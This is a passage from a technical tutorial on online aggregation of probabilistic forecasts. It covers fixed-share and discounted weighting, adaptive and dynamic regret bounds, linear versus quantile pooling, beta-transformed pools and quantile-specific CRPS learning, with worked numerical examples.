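Except under the log score, the bounds assume that losses are limited. For the CRPS, every outcome must lie in a fixed interval [a, b], and a single outcome outside it voids the guarantee. BOA estimates the range as it goes, but an unexpectedly large loss still loosens the bound in proportion to its size. Every forecaster must also report in every round, so the bounds don't cover forecasters that sometimes abstain. They also assume that each outcome arrives before the next forecast is due, which fails every day for a service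 that forecasts three days ahead.

### One fixed choice for the whole period

The main weakness is that the comparator, either a single forecaster or a mixture, stays the same for the entire series. Suppose the forecasters are again the two who always say 18 and 22, and the outcome switches from 18 to 22 halfway through 100 rounds. With the learning rate that suits 100 rounds and errors of up to 4, exponential weighting has a loss of 13 in the first half and 189 in the second. The total of 202 gives a regret of 2 against the best fixed mixture, far below the guaranteed limit of 23.5. Yet 25 rounds after the change, the forecaster who is now always right has a weight of only 0.3%.

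A higher learning rate η would not help, because the weights depend on total losses and the totals draw level only after round 100. The old leader therefore keeps the larger weight throughout the second half at any η. MLpol is also slow to adapt, since it gives the better forecaster no weight until the aggregator's total loss exceeds that forecaster's. In general, the longer a forecaster has been ahead, the longer these algorithms take to shift weight away from it. To respond sooner, an aggregator has to discount old losses or, as in fixed share, always keep a little weight on every forecaster.

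## Making the weights forget

Suppose forecaster A loses 0.2 a round and forecaster B loses 0.5, and after 500 rounds their loss rates swap. A's total loss is then 100 and B's is 250, so exponential weights with a learning rate of 1 give B a weight of about 10⁻⁶⁵. The gap between the totals now shrinks by 0.3 a round, so the two forecasters need another 500 rounds to reach equal weight, whatever the learning rate.

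If the aggregator's loss each round is the weighted average of the two forecasters' losses, which is the most it can be when the loss is convex, exponential weights lose 350.2 over the 1,000 rounds. Each forecaster alone loses 350, and a comparator that switched from A to B at the right moment would lose 200.

### Fixed share

In *Tracking the Best Expert* (Herbster and Warmuth, 1998), the remedy is to stop any weight from becoming that small. Their fixed-share algorithm first makes the usual exponential update, which gives weights v, and then redistributes a fraction α of the total weight equally:

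w_{k,t+1} = (1 − α) v_{k,t+1} + α/N

With α = 0 this is exponential weighting, and with α = 1 it is the simple average in every round. The algorithm still stores only one weight per forecaster. *Universal Codes from Switching Strategies* (2013) notes that Herbster and Warmuth's own version distributes a forecaster's share only among the others, which makes the bound slightly smaller.

With a learning rate of 1 and a share of 1%, B's weight falls to 1.9% during the first 500 rounds and stays there, because the exponential update removes about a quarter of it each round and the share adds the same amount back. After the swap, each update multiplies the ratio of B's weight to A's by e^0.3, or about 1.35. In the first round after the swap, the update raises B's weight from 1.90% to 2.55%, and the share then raises it to 3.02%.

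| Rounds since the swap | 0 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of B | 1.9% | 8.9% | 26% | 54% | 79% | 92% |

B has the larger weight after 12 rounds, and the total loss over the 1,000 rounds is 210 instead of 350.

While nothing changes, fixed share loses an extra 0.0057 a round because it keeps 1.9% of the weight on a forecaster that is worse by 0.3. Over the first 500 rounds, it loses 3.6 more than A, while exponential weights lose 0.8 more. But fixed share then saves 143 after the swap, which offsets the extra loss from about 25,000 rounds without a change.

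The losses in this example contain no noise, which makes a high learning rate look better than it would with noisy losses. If the difference between the two losses had a standard deviation of 1 around its mean of 0.3, the worse forecaster would have the lower total loss in about 17% of ten-round stretches, and a learning rate of 1 would shift a lot of weight to it each time. A rate of 0.1 is steadier, but with the same share, B's weight settles at 14%, each quiet round adds 0.043 to the loss, and B needs about 45 rounds to overtake A after the swap.

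### The bound for a comparator that switches

Herbster and Warmuth bounded the regret against the best sequence of forecasters that uses one forecaster at a time and switches k times in T rounds. The short proof here follows *Mirror Descent Meets Fixed Share (and feels no regret)* (Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and colleagues, 2012). Like the bound for exponential weights, it assumes convex losses between 0 and 1.

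1. By convexity and Hoeffding's lemma, the aggregator's loss in round t is at most ℓ_{i,t} + (1/η) ln(v_{i,t+1}/w_{i,t}) + η/8, for any forecaster i. Take i to be the comparator's choice in each round and add up the rounds.
2. If the comparator stays with forecaster i, the next weight w_{i,t+1} is at least (1 − α) v_{i,t+1}. The logarithms from the two rounds then cancel, except for a remainder of at most ln(1/(1 − α)).
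3. If the comparator switches, its new forecaster has a weight of at least α/N, so the switch costs at most ln(N/α).
4. The first forecaster starts at 1/N, which costs ln N, and the last v is at most 1, so it adds nothing.

The sum is

regret ≤ (1/η) [ ln N + k ln(N/α) + (T − 1 − k) ln(1/(1 − α)) ] + ηT/8

The best share is k/(T − 1), the rate at which the comparator switches. The bracket is then at most (k + 1) ln N + k ln((T − 1)/k) + k. Roughly, each switch adds ln N because the new forecaster is unknown and ln(T/k) because the time of the switch is unknown. *Score-based change point detection via tracking the best of infinitely many experts* (2024) describes fixed share as exponential weighting over all possible sequences of forecasters, with a prior that makes frequent switching unlikely. There are N^T such sequences, but the algorithm needs only N weights.

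With three forecasters, 1,000 rounds, four switches and the best learning rate, the regret is at most 126, compared with 23.4 against a single forecaster. For a mixable loss the ηT/8 term disappears, and under the Brier score the bound is about 16.

These bounds can be very loose. In the swap example, the two losses never differ by more than 0.3, which reduces the last term to 11.3 and the whole bound to 27.3, but the actual regret against the comparator that switches at the right moment is 10. Under the CRPS with temperatures between −10 and 40 degrees, the permitted rate is 0.04, so every logarithm in the bound is multiplied by 25. For three forecasters and 20 switches in ten years of daily forecasts, the bound is about 3,680 degrees, or one degree a day. A designer can still use fixed share on temperatures, but has to justify it by testing rather than rely on the bound.

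### Discounts and windows

Another way to forget is to shrink the old losses. An aggregator with discounted losses multiplies each forecaster's total loss by a factor γ below 1, adds the latest loss, and computes exponential weights from the result. A loss from s rounds ago counts γ^s times as much as the latest one. The memory length is h = 1/(1 − γ), so γ = 0.99 gives a memory of 100 rounds.

In the swap example, A's discounted lead cannot grow beyond 0.3 × 100 = 30. After the swap, it reaches zero when the rounds before and after the swap carry equal weight, which takes about 0.69h, or 69 rounds. That number doesn't depend on the learning rate or the size of the gap. If the gap were 0.03 instead of 0.3, discounting would still take 69 rounds, while fixed share, which reacts faster to larger gaps, would slow from 12 rounds to about 45.

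A sliding window adds up only the last L losses and gives them equal weight. After two forecasters swap places, their totals take L/2 rounds to become equal. When losses are independent, a window of 2h rounds distinguishes a real difference between two forecasters from noise as well as a discount with memory h does. A window of 200 rounds therefore matches a discount with memory 100, but it takes 100 rounds to equalize the totals after a swap, while the discount takes 69. The window also requires storing every loss in it, and the weights can jump when a very large loss drops out.

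Fixed share also applies a kind of discounting. Gibbs and Candès write its weights as a mixture of terms, each of which counts only the losses since a particular past round, and a factor of (1 − α) per round shrinks the terms that start earlier. After a break, the terms that started recently exclude the old leader's good record. In their simulations, fixed share and a version of BOA, which uses cumulative losses, each chose among correctors with different step sizes. BOA adapted more slowly than fixed share after sudden changes in the size of the shifts, but did slightly better on stationary data.

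### Regimes that come back

After each switch, fixed share has to find the new best forecaster among all N, even if that forecaster was also best a month ago. *Putting Bayes to sleep* (Adamskiy, Warmuth and Koolen, 2012) compares its sharing step to a weak restart. *Tracking a Small Set of Experts by Mixing Past Posteriors* (Bousquet and Warmuth, 2002) replaces the equal weights in that step with the aggregator's past weights. The simplest version redistributes α according to the average of all past weight vectors. Another weights each past vector in inverse proportion to its age. In both versions, a forecaster that has led before keeps a higher weight than one that never has.

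One experiment used artificial data with 20,000 forecasters, only three of which were ever good, over seven stretches of 200 rounds. Exponential weights stayed with the first good forecaster. Fixed share recovered each time the best forecaster changed, with about the same extra loss each time. Mixing past weights recovered faster whenever an earlier leader returned.

In another test, one forecaster was best for 200 rounds at a time and a second was best for 50 rounds in between. The short stretches ended before fixed share could raise the second forecaster's weight, and fixed share did worse than plain exponential weights. When the aggregator also mixed in past weights, the second forecaster started each short stretch with a higher weight, and after about five short stretches the aggregator could follow it. The results favour all the methods somewhat, since the parameters were set using the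 true number of switches.

The advantage depends heavily on the number of forecasters. If m of them take turns being best, a returning leader starts from a weight of roughly α/m instead of α/N. The number of rounds this saves is about ln(N/m) divided by the product of the learning rate and the gap. With the swap example's rate and gap, the saving is 29 rounds for three good forecasters among 20,000, but only about five for two among ten. Bousquet and Warmuth's bound replaces most of the k ln N in the fixed-share bound with m ln N, but adds a term of about k ln(Tm/k), so it can be lower only when N exceeds roughly m times the length of a typical regime. For three forecasters and regimes of 100 rounds, that means a pool of more than 300, so someone combining five weather models will gain little from the method.

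Mixing in the plain average requires storing only that average and the current weights. The version that favours recent vectors needs every past vector, or an approximation that keeps about ln t vectors at round t. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues later found an update with a slightly better bound that stores one extra number per forecaster, its highest past weight after decay.

### Guarantees on every interval

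A forecaster can do badly for a month even when its total regret is bounded, including against a switching comparator. Hazan and Seshadhri (2009), in *Efficient learning algorithms for changing environments*, therefore define adaptive regret as the largest regret over any interval, where the comparator may differ between intervals. In the earlier example where the outcome moves from 18 to 22 halfway through, exponential weights had a total regret of only 2 but a regret of 189 over the second half.

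Hazan and Seshadhri's algorithm, Follow-the-Leading-History, starts a new copy of an ordinary online algorithm in every round and treats the copies as forecasters. The copy that starts just after a break uses no data from before it. A rule similar to fixed share gives each new copy some weight, and a schedule removes most copies as they age, so only about log T of them run at once. For exp-concave losses, the regret on every interval is at most of order (log T)². On portfolios of S&P 500 stocks over 1,000 trading days, the adaptive version of a standard algorithm earned one to two percentage points more per year.

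For general convex losses, the best possible adaptive regret is of order √T, which is no help on an interval shorter than √T. *Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* (Daniely, Gonen and Shalev-Shwartz, 2015) defines an algorithm as strongly adaptive if its regret on every interval of length τ is close to the best possible for a series of only τ rounds. Its method runs one copy of a base algorithm on each interval in a fixed set of intervals whose lengths are powers of two. At round 1,000, ten copies are active. A copy gains weight when it does better than the aggregate and loses weight when it does worse, and copies on short intervals change weight faster. The guarantee extends to every interval because any interval can be pieced together from intervals in the set.

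With N forecasters, the regret on an interval I that ends in round s is of order (√(ln N) + log s) √|I|. The constants are so large that one term in the full theorem, 40 log(s + 1) √|I|, falls below the trivial limit of one unit of loss per round only on intervals of roughly 250,000 rounds or more. For a daily forecast, the theorem describes how regret grows with interval length but gives no usable limit.

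Fixed share does better if the designer can specify a time scale. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues prove that, with N forecasters and parameters tuned for intervals of up to τ rounds, its regret on each such interval is at most √((τ/2) ln(eNτ)). For three forecasters and τ = 100, the bound is 18.3.

### Dynamic regret and path length

In some series the best mixture changes gradually. Let u_t be the comparator's weights in round t. Dynamic regret is the aggregator's total loss minus the total loss of the forecasts made with u_1, …, u_T. The comparator's path length is the sum of the distances between u_t and u_{t−1}. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues measure distance by the amount of weight moved between forecasters, so a complete switch counts as 1 and moving a hundredth of the weight counts as 0.01. Their bound for fixed share holds with the path length in place of k, provided that the aggregator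 uses the gradient trick when it competes with mixtures. The bound is therefore the same for a comparator that steadily moves all its weight from A to B over 100 rounds as for one that does so in a single round.

No algorithm can keep up with a comparator whose path length is unlimited. In the earlier example, one forecaster always predicts 0, the other always predicts 1, and a fair coin decides each outcome. An unrestricted comparator picks the right forecaster every round and has zero loss, so any algorithm has an expected dynamic regret of T/2. The coin stays fair throughout, so the comparator is only following noise, and its path length is about T/2.

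Limiting the comparator to one switch every L rounds makes the problem easier but doesn't eliminate regret. On the coin tosses, any algorithm falls about 0.4√L behind the better forecaster in each block of L rounds, or about 0.4 T/√L over all T rounds. For 1,000 rounds in blocks of 100, no algorithm can guarantee an expected regret below about 40, while the fixed-share bound with nine switches is 171. *Adaptive and Efficient Algorithms for Tracking the Best Expert* (2019) covers refinements whose bounds shrink when the comparator's losses are small.

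Path length also determines how much memory is best. Wang, Goude and Yao (2026), in *Hedging Memory Horizons for Non-Stationary Prediction via Online Aggregation*, study weights fitted by least squares to discounted past data, with a constant term and no requirement that the weights sum to one. If d is the number of coefficients, P the comparator's path length and h the memory, the excess squared error is at most of order

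dT/h + hP

The first term grows as the memory gets shorter, because there are fewer data for estimating d coefficients, and the second grows as it gets longer, because the weights lag further behind the comparator. The two terms balance at h = √(dT/P), up to constants, so if the comparator moves four times as far, the best memory is half as long. Since nobody knows P in advance, Wang and colleagues run several memory lengths in parallel.

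### Choosing a method and its settings

The methods differ in what they need to know and in which kind of shift they handle well.

| Method | What to set | Storage and computing | Abrupt break | Gradual drift | Recurring regimes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed share | Learning rate, share | One weight per forecaster | Fast when the gap is large | Follows with a moderate lag | Relearns each time |
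| Discounted losses | Learning rate, memory h | One total per forecaster | About 0.7h rounds | Lags by about h rounds | Forgets old regimes |
| Sliding window of L rounds | Learning rate, L | L losses per forecaster | About L/2 rounds | Lags by about L/2 rounds | Forgets completely after L rounds |
| Mixing past weights | Learning rate, share, how past weights decay | Two or more numbers per forecaster | Like fixed share | Like fixed share | Faster, if the pool is large |
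| Strongly adaptive | Range of the losses | About log t copies of a base algorithm | Adapts at any time scale, with large constants | Same | Relearns each time |

Suppose the drift is gradual, with A's advantage of 0.3 shrinking steadily to zero over 300 rounds and B gaining an equal advantage over the next 300. With a rate of 1 and a share of 1%, fixed share gives B the larger weight about 47 rounds after the two are equally good. A discount with a memory of 100 takes about 100 rounds. Neither delay adds much loss, because the forecasters are still nearly equal.

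Fixed share is a sensible default for a small pool. To choose the share, decide on a time scale L, the number of rounds for which one forecaster typically stays best. On an interval of that length, the bound charges ln(N/α) for finding the forecaster and L ln(1/(1 − α)) for staying with it. When α is at most 1/2, the second charge is at most 2αL. The sum ln(N/α) + 2αL has the derivative −1/α + 2L, which is zero at

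α = 1/(2L)

Gibbs and Candès use this value, α = 1/(2L), which gives a share of 0.5% for a time scale of 100 rounds and 0.1% for 500 rounds. For small α the second charge is closer to αL, which would give α = 1/L, but the choice hardly matters because the total charge differs by only about 0.2 before division by the learning rate.

For a loss that is convex but not mixable, the same analysis gives a learning rate of

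η = √( (ln(NL) + 2) / (sum of squared losses over L rounds) )

In the swap example with L = 100, the better forecaster's squared losses sum to 4 and the rate is 1.35, close to the 1 used there. Gibbs and Candès use L = 500 in their experiments. In *Adaptive Bayesian Online Learning via Expert Aggregation*, Jun and Ohn (2026) also fix the share at 0.1% and recompute the learning rate each round from the squared losses of the last 100 rounds.

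For a mixable loss, the loss function sets the highest rate that keeps the stronger guarantee, so only the share is left to choose. At that rate, the weights can adapt too slowly. If the rate is 0.04, the share is 0.5%, and two temperature forecasters differ in CRPS by half a degree, the better one needs about 80 days to get the larger weight after the two swap ranks. A service that has to respond within a month needs a higher rate and loses the stronger guarantee.

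Bousquet shows in *A Note on Parameter Tuning for On-line Shifting Algorithms* how to tune the share automatically when the time scale is unknown. The extra loss is small, equal to that of estimating the bias of a coin, but the memory required grows with the length of the series. Running fixed share with shares of 10%, 1% and 0.1% and combining the three results with exponential weights needs less memory. Under a mixable loss, the total loss is then at most (ln 3)/η more than that of the best of the three shares.

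## Combining whole distributions without distorting their spread

The same weights can give quite different combined forecasts, because there are several ways to average distributions. The linear pool averages probabilities, so its probability of a temperature below 20 degrees is the weighted average of the forecasters' probabilities. Quantile averaging takes the weighted average of the forecasters' 90% quantiles as the combined 90% quantile, and does the same at every other level. On a graph of the distribution functions, the linear pool averages vertically and quantile averaging averages horizontally. Both methods give the same mean, but their spreads can differ considerably.

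### Averaging probabilities or quantiles

Suppose one forecaster reports N(−1, 1), a normal distribution with mean −1 and variance 1, another reports N(1, 1), and each has a weight of one half. The linear pool's variance is the average of the forecasters' variances plus the variance of their means, or 1 + 1 = 2. At level p, the forecasters' quantiles are −1 + z_p and 1 + z_p, where z_p is the standard normal quantile. These average to z_p, so the quantile average is N(0, 1). The central 90% interval extends 2.28 on either side of zero for the pool and 1.64 for the quantile average.

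The right spread depends on why the forecasters disagree. If one of them is right in each round and a coin toss decides which, the outcomes follow the pool's distribution, and the quantile average's 90% intervals cover only 74% of them. If both know the correct spread but their means are off by equal amounts in opposite directions, the outcomes follow N(0, 1), and the pool's 90% intervals cover 98% of them.

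The choice matters most when the forecasts describe alternative scenarios. If a storm could pass on either side of a wind farm, one model may forecast wind speeds of N(5, 1) and another N(25, 1). The pool has two peaks, one at each model's forecast. The quantile average is N(15, 1), which is centred on a speed that both models give almost no probability.

*Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* (2013) shows that, with equal weights, the quantile average always has a lower variance than the average of probabilities. The evidence on whether this helps is mixed. The same paper found that the quantile average did better on forecasts of economic growth and inflation from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, both when the average of probabilities was too narrow and when it was too wide. But *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence* examined 49 studies of expert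 judgment and found that quantile averages gave the most informative distributions but were less well calibrated. A test at the 5% level would reject their calibration in 28 of the studies.

A quantile average has roughly the average spread of its members, so it will usually be overconfident if they are. The linear pool adds spread wherever the members disagree, which can offset their overconfidence. *Combining predictive distributions* (Gneiting and Ranjan, 2013) partly attributes the linear pool's success in practice to this effect, since the forecasts people combine are often too narrow.

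Quantile averaging is convenient when forecasters already report quantiles. *Quantile combination for the EEM20 wind power forecasting competition* (2020) describes an entry that combined a tree-based model with a smoother additive model by weighting their quantiles. The combination beat both models in all four Swedish price regions and finished second in the competition.

Another option is to take the median of the forecasters' probabilities at each value, which limits the influence of a single extreme forecast. For example, the median of N(−1, 1), N(1, 1) and N(9, 1) is N(1, 1). *Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions* shows that the median is better calibrated than the average of probabilities when the forecasters are independent and well calibrated.

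### Why a pool of calibrated forecasts is too wide

Ranjan and Gneiting (2010) proved in *Combining probability forecasts* that an average of calibrated forecasts is never calibrated when the forecasts differ and each has a positive weight. Suppose it rains on half of all days, and each of two forecasters has a signal that is right 70% of the time. The signals are independent given the weather. Each forecaster reports a 70% or 30% chance of rain and is calibrated. When both report 70%, their average is also 70%, but it rains on 0.49/(0.49 + 0.09), or 84%, of such days, because the forecasters have separate evidence that averaging doesn't take into account.

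Gneiting and Ranjan extended the result to whole distributions. They measure dispersion by the variance of F_t(y_t), the quantity plotted in the calibration histogram. For a calibrated forecaster, F_t(y_t) is uniform between 0 and 1, so its variance is 1/12, or about 0.083. A lower variance means the forecasts are too wide, and a higher one means they are too narrow.

1. The pool's distribution function is a weighted average, so its value at the outcome is the weighted average of the forecasters' values.
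2. The variance of a weighted average is at most the largest of the individual variances, which are all 1/12 if the forecasters are calibrated.
3. It can equal 1/12 only if the forecasters' values are perfectly correlated. Since each is uniform between 0 and 1, they would then have to be identical in every round, which contradicts the assumption that the forecasts differ.

The pool's variance is therefore below 1/12. This holds for any positive weights, so learning better weights does not solve the problem unless one forecaster ends up with all the weight.

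Quantile averaging reduces this problem but does not remove it. Suppose the outcome is X_1 + X_2 + ε, where the three terms are independent standard normal variables. One forecaster sees X_1 and reports N(X_1, 2), and the other sees X_2 and reports N(X_2, 2). Both are calibrated. The equally weighted quantile average also has a variance of 2, but the variance of its errors is only 1.5, because averaging cancels part of the individual forecasters' errors. Its 90% intervals therefore cover about 94% of outcomes. The linear pool has the same mean but an average variance of 2.5, and its 90% intervals cover about 96%. A forecaster who saw both inputs could report a variance of 1.

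### Correcting the spread of a pool

The beta-transformed linear pool passes the pool's probabilities through the distribution function B of a beta distribution:

G(y) = B_{α,β}( w_1 F_1(y) + … + w_K F_K(y) )

Setting α = β = 1 gives the ordinary pool. Equal values of α and β above 1 move probabilities away from one half, which narrows the distribution. Equal values below 1 widen it, and unequal values also shift it. In the rain example, α = β = 3 turns the average of 0.70 into 0.84, very close to the true frequency.

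For the forecasts N(−1, 1) and N(1, 1), α = β = 2 works well if the outcomes follow N(0, 1). The beta distribution function is then 3u² − 2u³. The true probability of an outcome below 1.645 is 0.95. The pool gives 0.868, and the transformation raises this to 0.952.

Gneiting and Ranjan prove that, for any fixed weights, α and β can be chosen to give F_t(y_t) any variance between 0 and 1/4, including the desired 1/12. When α and β are equal, very small values move F_t(y_t) towards one half in every round, and very large ones move it towards 0 or 1. *Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology* (2025) concludes that the method therefore produces calibrated forecasts, but the theorem doesn't prove this, because a variable can have a variance of 1/12 without being uniform.

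An older remedy, the spread-adjusted linear pool, multiplies the width of each forecast by a constant c before pooling. In weather applications, estimates of c have ranged from 0.65 to 1.03. This method cannot remove the spread that comes from differences between the forecasts' means. If two equally weighted forecasts have means of −1 and 1 and each has a variance of 1, the pool's variance is 1 + c², which stays above 1 however small c is.

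To compare the methods, Gneiting and Ranjan simulated outcomes as the sum of a public signal, three private signals and noise. Each of three forecasters saw the public signal and one private signal, and reported the correct distribution given those two signals. Gneiting and Ranjan fitted the combinations on 500 rounds and tested them on another 500.

| Forecast | Variance of F_t(y_t) | Typical standard deviation | Log score |
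|---|---|---|---|
| Best single forecaster | 0.085 | 1.73 | 1.992 |
| Linear pool | 0.066 | 1.94 | 1.922 |
| Spread-adjusted pool | 0.081 | 1.62 | 1.892 |
| Beta-transformed pool | 0.084 | 1.57 | 1.886 |

The linear pool was clearly too wide, yet it scored better than any single forecaster. The beta transformation then improved the score by about half as much as pooling had. An equally weighted quantile average, which the comparison did not include, would also do well. Its standard deviation would be 1.77, compared with 1.56 for its errors, and its expected log score would be about 1.88. A simpler method can therefore provide much of the beta transformation's benefit, at least when the forecasts are normal and have similar spreads.

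Gneiting and Ranjan fit α, β and the weights by optimising the log score. *Combining predictive distributions for statistical post-processing of ensemble forecasts* (2016) instead uses numerical integration to minimise the average CRPS over a training period. The review *Forecast combinations* (2022) reports that a more flexible Bayesian extension of the method substantially outperformed the linear pool in simulations and empirical examples.

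The transformation set by α and β is the same whether or not the forecasters disagree. If both report N(0, 1) and are right, the pool is already correct. With α = β = 2, its 90% interval would shrink to 1.10 either side of zero and cover only 73% of outcomes. Parameters fitted when the forecasters often disagree can make the combined forecast overconfident once they start to agree.

### Learning the beta transformation online

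In van der Meer, Pinson and colleagues (2024), *CRPS-based online learning for nonlinear probabilistic forecast combination*, the weights, α and β all change as outcomes arrive. Kariniotakis, van der Meer and Camal (2023), in *Improving probabilistic wind power forecasting*, describe the algorithm. After each outcome, it computes the gradient of the CRPS with respect to all the parameters. For the weight of forecaster k, this is

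∫ 2 (G(x) − 1{x ≥ y}) b(u(x)) F_k(x) dx

where u(x) is the linear pool's probability at x and b is the beta density. An online Newton step then updates the parameters. In its standard form, with g_t for the gradient and θ_t for the parameters,

A_t = A_{t−1} + g_t g_tᵀ and θ_{t+1} = θ_t − (1/κ) A_t⁻¹ g_t

where κ is a tuning constant. The matrix A_t makes the steps smaller in directions where past gradients were large. A projection then ensures that the weights sum to one.

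Kariniotakis and colleagues justify the Newton step by the exp-concavity of the CRPS, the curvature property that allows a regret of order ln T. But the CRPS is exp-concave in the combined distribution, which depends nonlinearly on α and β, so the usual bound does not automatically extend to these parameters.

On stationary synthetic series, van der Meer and colleagues found that the algorithm's performance converged to that of the best combination in hindsight. On data from a wind farm in mid-western France, the algorithm outperformed the best combination in hindsight. This is possible because that combination keeps the same parameters throughout, while the algorithm can follow changes in the forecasters' accuracy.

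The wind farm has a capacity of 16 MW, and the data run from September 2018 to October 2019 at 15-minute resolution. Three statistical models, each run separately with weather forecasts from three services, produced nine forecasts. Kariniotakis and colleagues used four months for tuning and eight for testing. The online combination's CRPS was lower than the best single forecaster's, by 1.5% at 15 minutes ahead and 7.5% at 24 hours ahead, and the combination was also better calibrated. These percentages don't show how much of the gain came from the beta transformation, since an online linear pool might also have beaten the best single forecaster.

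### Weights that differ between quantiles

One forecaster may be better at the centre of a distribution and another in its tails. Berrisch and Ziel therefore give each forecaster a weight that depends on the quantile level p as well as on time:

q_t(p) = w_{1,t}(p) q_{1,t}(p) + … + w_{K,t}(p) q_{K,t}(p)

where q_{k,t}(p) is the quantile that forecaster k reports. Because the CRPS integrates the pinball loss over all levels, choosing the best weights at each level separately also minimises the CRPS. With 99 percentiles, the CRPS is approximately twice their average pinball loss, and an aggregator can treat them as 99 separate forecasting problems. In hindsight, the best level-specific weights are never worse than the best constant ones, and they are strictly better unless the best weights happen to be the same at every level.

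In Berrisch and Ziel's main simulation, the outcome follows N(0, 1), forecaster A reports N(−1, 1) and forecaster B reports N(3, 4). Where the true quantile is z, A's quantile is z − 1 and B's is 3 + 2z. A weighted average of the two equals z if A's weight is (z + 3)/(z + 4), which is 0.40 at the 1% quantile, 0.75 at the median and 0.84 at the 99% quantile. Although these weights vary a lot, the best constant weight gives an expected CRPS of 0.572, only 1.4% above the minimum of 0.564.

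Weights that vary by quantile level can make the combined quantiles cross. Suppose forecaster A's 50% and 60% quantiles are 20.0 and 20.5, while forecaster B's are 24.0 and 24.5. If A has a weight of 0.5 at the 50% level and 0.8 at the 60% level, the combined quantiles are 22.0 and 21.3, which is impossible for a valid distribution. Sorting the quantiles fixes this and never increases their total pinball loss. With an outcome of 21, for example, sorting lowers the total from 0.62 to 0.55. Berrisch and Ziel's *Probabilistic Forecast Combination Using CRPS Learning* documents the R package profoc, which sorts by default. If the weights are the same at every level, the combined quantiles cannot cross unless a forecaster's own quantiles do.

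Neighbouring quantiles usually need similar weights, so smoothing the weights across quantile levels can reduce noise. One approach writes each forecaster's weights as a combination of a few spline curves and learns only the coefficients. The other updates the weights at each level separately, then fits a smooth curve to them. The fit minimises the squared distance to the unsmoothed weights plus λ times a penalty on the curve's slope and curvature. With λ = 0 the weights are unchanged, and a very large λ makes them constant across levels. In each round, the algorithm uses the λ that would have given the lowest total loss so far.

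The weights come from Bernstein online aggregation with the gradient trick. Berrisch and Ziel prove two convergence results for running it separately at every level, both of which compare expected losses given the past and hold with high probability. The average excess loss over the best fixed mixture at each level is of order √((ln K)/t) after t rounds, apart from a ln ln t factor. This result requires the average squared excess losses to converge, which they do if the differences between the forecasters' and the aggregator's losses are stationary. The average excess loss over the best single forecaster at each level falls faster, at a rate of about (ln K)/t.

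The faster rate is possible because the expected pinball loss is curved, even though the loss itself consists of two straight lines. The slope of the expected loss at q is the probability that the outcome falls below q, minus the quantile level p, so its curvature is the density of the outcome at q. The proof requires this density to stay above some positive number wherever it is not zero, which rules out normal distributions and any others with unbounded tails.

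### Flexibility and noise

Flexible weights can match the best combination more closely, but the aggregator has to estimate them from the same number of outcomes. If the combined quantile misses the best value by a small distance d, the expected pinball loss rises by about half the density times d². In the simulation, the forecasters' medians are 4 apart, so an error of 0.1 in a weight moves the combined median by 0.4 and raises its expected loss by 8%. If the medians were only 0.4 apart, the same error would raise the loss by about a hundredth as much. Flexible weights can therefore help or hurt most where the forecasters disagree strongly.

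Tail weights are especially hard to learn. With a memory of 100 rounds, only about one outcome should fall below the 1% quantile, so a single extreme day can dominate the estimate. Smoothing across quantile levels helps because it also uses evidence from nearby levels.

Berrisch and Ziel found that when the outcome's distribution was fixed, learning weights separately for each level beat constant weights once there were enough observations. Smoothing improved the results at all three sample sizes (32, 128 and 512 rounds). They then let the outcome's mean drift and added forgetting, which discounts past regret. The scores below are pinball losses averaged over 1,000 simulations, and are about half the CRPS.

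| Weights | Without forgetting | With forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| Separate at each level | 0.2956 | 0.2943 |
| Smoothed across levels | 0.2953 | 0.2930 |

Smoothing reduced the loss by 0.0003 without forgetting and by 0.0013 with it. Smoothing probably helps more with forgetting because forgetting leaves fewer effective observations, which makes the weights noisier. The two methods together reduced the loss by about 0.9%. However, as Berrisch and Ziel acknowledge, the convergence guarantees no longer hold with exponential forgetting.

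Their test on real data used daily prices of European emission allowances from 2013 to 2020. Five statistical models forecast the log price, each refitted on the previous 250 days, which left 1,841 days for testing. Only one model did better than an equally weighted quantile average, by 0.037 in the table's units. The table shows results for Bernstein online aggregation with different kinds of weights, and negative numbers are improvements over equal weights.

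| Weights across levels | Score difference × 10⁴ | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| One constant weight per forecaster | −0.118 | 0.146 |
| Learned at each level, then averaged to a constant | −0.138 | 0.020 |
| Learned separately at each level | −0.170 | 0.055 |
| Combination of spline curves | −0.173 | 0.062 |
| Learned at each level, then smoothed | −0.182 | 0.039 |

About a third of the largest improvement came from letting the weights vary between levels. The gains are at most about 0.002% of the price, and the statistical evidence for them is weak because Berrisch and Ziel tested 28 combinations without adjusting the p-values for the number of tests. Constant weights had the lowest p-value despite a smaller average gain, which Berrisch and Ziel attribute to flexible weights producing more volatile forecasts.

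Too much flexibility can make a combination worse than equal weights. On the same data, a quantile regression with unrestricted weights fitted to the last 30 days was worse than equal weights by 3.48 in the same units, while even the worst single model was worse by only 2.10. When the weights at each quantile level had to be non-negative and sum to one, the regression was slightly better than equal weights, by 0.019.

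Using the same weights at every quantile level is therefore a sensible starting point when the series or the memory is short. Before adding flexibility, it helps to compare the forecasters' pinball losses at several levels. If one forecaster is clearly better in the lower tail and another in the upper tail, smoothed level-specific weights are worth testing. They are also promising when the forecasters allow different ranges of outcomes, for example when only one can predict negative prices. *Multivariate probabilistic CRPS learning with an application to day-ahead electricity prices* (Berrisch and Ziel, 2024) extends the method to forecasts of several variables at once.

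Level-specific weights will not correct every error in spread. If the weights are non-negative and sum to one, each combined quantile lies between the lowest and highest quantiles the forecasters report at that level. In the example with inputs X_1 and X_2, the two forecasters are equally good at every level, so the best weights are all one half and the combination remains too wide. Narrowing it further requires a beta transformation or a corrector.

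## Correcting a forecast from its own recent errors

A corrector can remove a bias that all the forecasters share, or narrow a combined distribution that is too wide. It works on the final forecast of a single model or an aggregator and needs no access to the underlying models.

### A running bias term

The simplest corrector adds a number θ_t to the forecast f_t. When the outcome y_t arrives, the corrected forecast has missed by g_t = f_t + θ_t − y_t, and the corrector moves a fraction η of the way against that miss:

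θ_{t+1} = θ_t − η g_t

Here η is the step size. If the corrected forecast was 2 degrees too high and η = 0.1, the next correction is 0.2 degrees lower. Suppose a change in a measuring instrument makes every forecast 5 units too high. After n rounds, the remaining bias is 5 × 0.9ⁿ, which is 2.4 after 7 rounds and below 0.5 after 22.

On any sequence whose errors stay bounded, the average bias of the corrected forecasts goes to zero. To see this, write the update as g_t = (θ_t − θ_{t+1})/η and add it up over T rounds. The intermediate corrections cancel, which leaves

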